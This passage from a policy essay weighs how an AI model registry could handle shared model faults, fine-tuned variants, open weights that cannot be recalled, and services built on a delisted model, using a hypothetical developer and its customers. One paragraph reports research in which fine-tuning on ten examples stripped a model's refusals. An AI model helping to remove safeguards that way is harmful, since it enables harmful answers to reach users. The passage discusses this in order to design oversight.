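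Links between models and services would expose shared faults, which rebranding hides on the ELD list. If officials find a fault in Heron, they can see that PickRight may have it too. Marlow shouldn't have to compile the list of services that use Heron, because it may not know what its customers build. It is easier for each registered service to name its model, as in China, and for software to assemble the list from those entries. The EU could do this by adding one field to Annex VIII. But a list of Marlow's customers is valuable to its competitors, so the registry might show the public only the number of customers, 400, and show officials the names. The list would also go out of date whenever a provider switched its service to another model without updating the entry.

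An expiry date clears out abandoned entries like those on the Safe Harbor list, as long as software removes or marks them automatically. But if someone at Marlow forgets the date, 400 services could lose their legal basis overnight. A "renewal overdue" label, followed by a grace period of a couple of months, would prevent this at almost no cost.

### Fine-tuned copies

Developers can cheaply fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, so there are a great many variants. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosts more than two million models, many of them variants of others. An official who spent ten minutes on each would need about 200 years of full-time work.

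Most laws therefore set a threshold based on computing power. In New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Hardly any fine-tuned copies reach either threshold.

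But a small change can make a safe model dangerous. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. That model is now very old, and OpenAI could block such training on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded a model can train it without that obstacle. A registry with a threshold based on computing power would list the safe original but not the dangerous copy.

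A reasonable compromise is a short entry for widely used modified copies, giving the parent model, who modified it and what changed. Sites that host models could collect this at upload and send it to the registry once a copy passes, say, 10,000 downloads. People who remove safeguards on purpose may lie on the form or share the copy elsewhere. The entry would mainly help honest users who want to know whether the model they downloaded comes from one with a known fault.

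### Open weights that nobody can recall

Suppose Marlow had published the weights of Heron 2.0 for anyone to download. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, but Marlow couldn't disable files on other people's computers. A kettle recall also misses some kettles, but people can copy Heron's weights, so a single remaining file is enough to make the model widely available again.

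Delisting a model would still have some effect, because hosting sites could take it down, cloud companies could stop offering it, and businesses that may only use registered models would have to replace it. This resembles the FCC's power to block new sales of equipment while owners keep using what they have. The fingerprint would help hosting sites find exact copies, but many users compress a model to run it on a cheaper computer, which changes the fingerprint. Sites would have to recognize those copies by name or behavior.

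Removing a model from the registry has little effect once its weights are public, so the registry has to rely mainly on checks before release. It makes sense to review the evidence file for a frontier model before the developer publishes its weights, even if hosted models can be listed immediately and reviewed later. This would delay open developers, many of them small, but not their closed competitors. A time limit on the review would reduce the unfairness, but it would not stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model the next day.

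### Services that depend on a delisted model

If the registry removes Heron 2.1, the makers of the 400 services built on it face a problem they didn't cause. Marlow can switch the model off in minutes, but PickRight's maker can't just substitute another, because the scores would change and its declaration of conformity would no longer describe the product. The Commission estimated in 2021 that an assessment costs between €3,000 and €7,500. If all 400 services were high-risk systems and needed new assessments, the total would be between €1.2 million and €3 million, which the customers would pay under the ELD rule.

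The deadline for services to switch models should depend on why the model was removed from the registry. If Marlow failed to renew its entry, shutting down a hospital's software makes nobody safer, and something like the truckers' 60 days seems fair. If Heron is helping people break into computer networks, 60 days is far too long. Other faults fall between these cases and don't concern most users. A model that gives dangerous advice about chemistry may still score job applications safely if PickRight's maker controls every question the model receives. The registry could let such services continue for a limited time while Marlow closes general access.

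Service providers can also prepare. PickRight's maker could test its tool on a second model and name that model in its own entry, so it could switch within a day. It would have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed, which could nearly double its testing costs. The expense is probably worthwhile for software that hospitals rely on, but an employer whose hiring tool goes down can have people read the applications for a few weeks.
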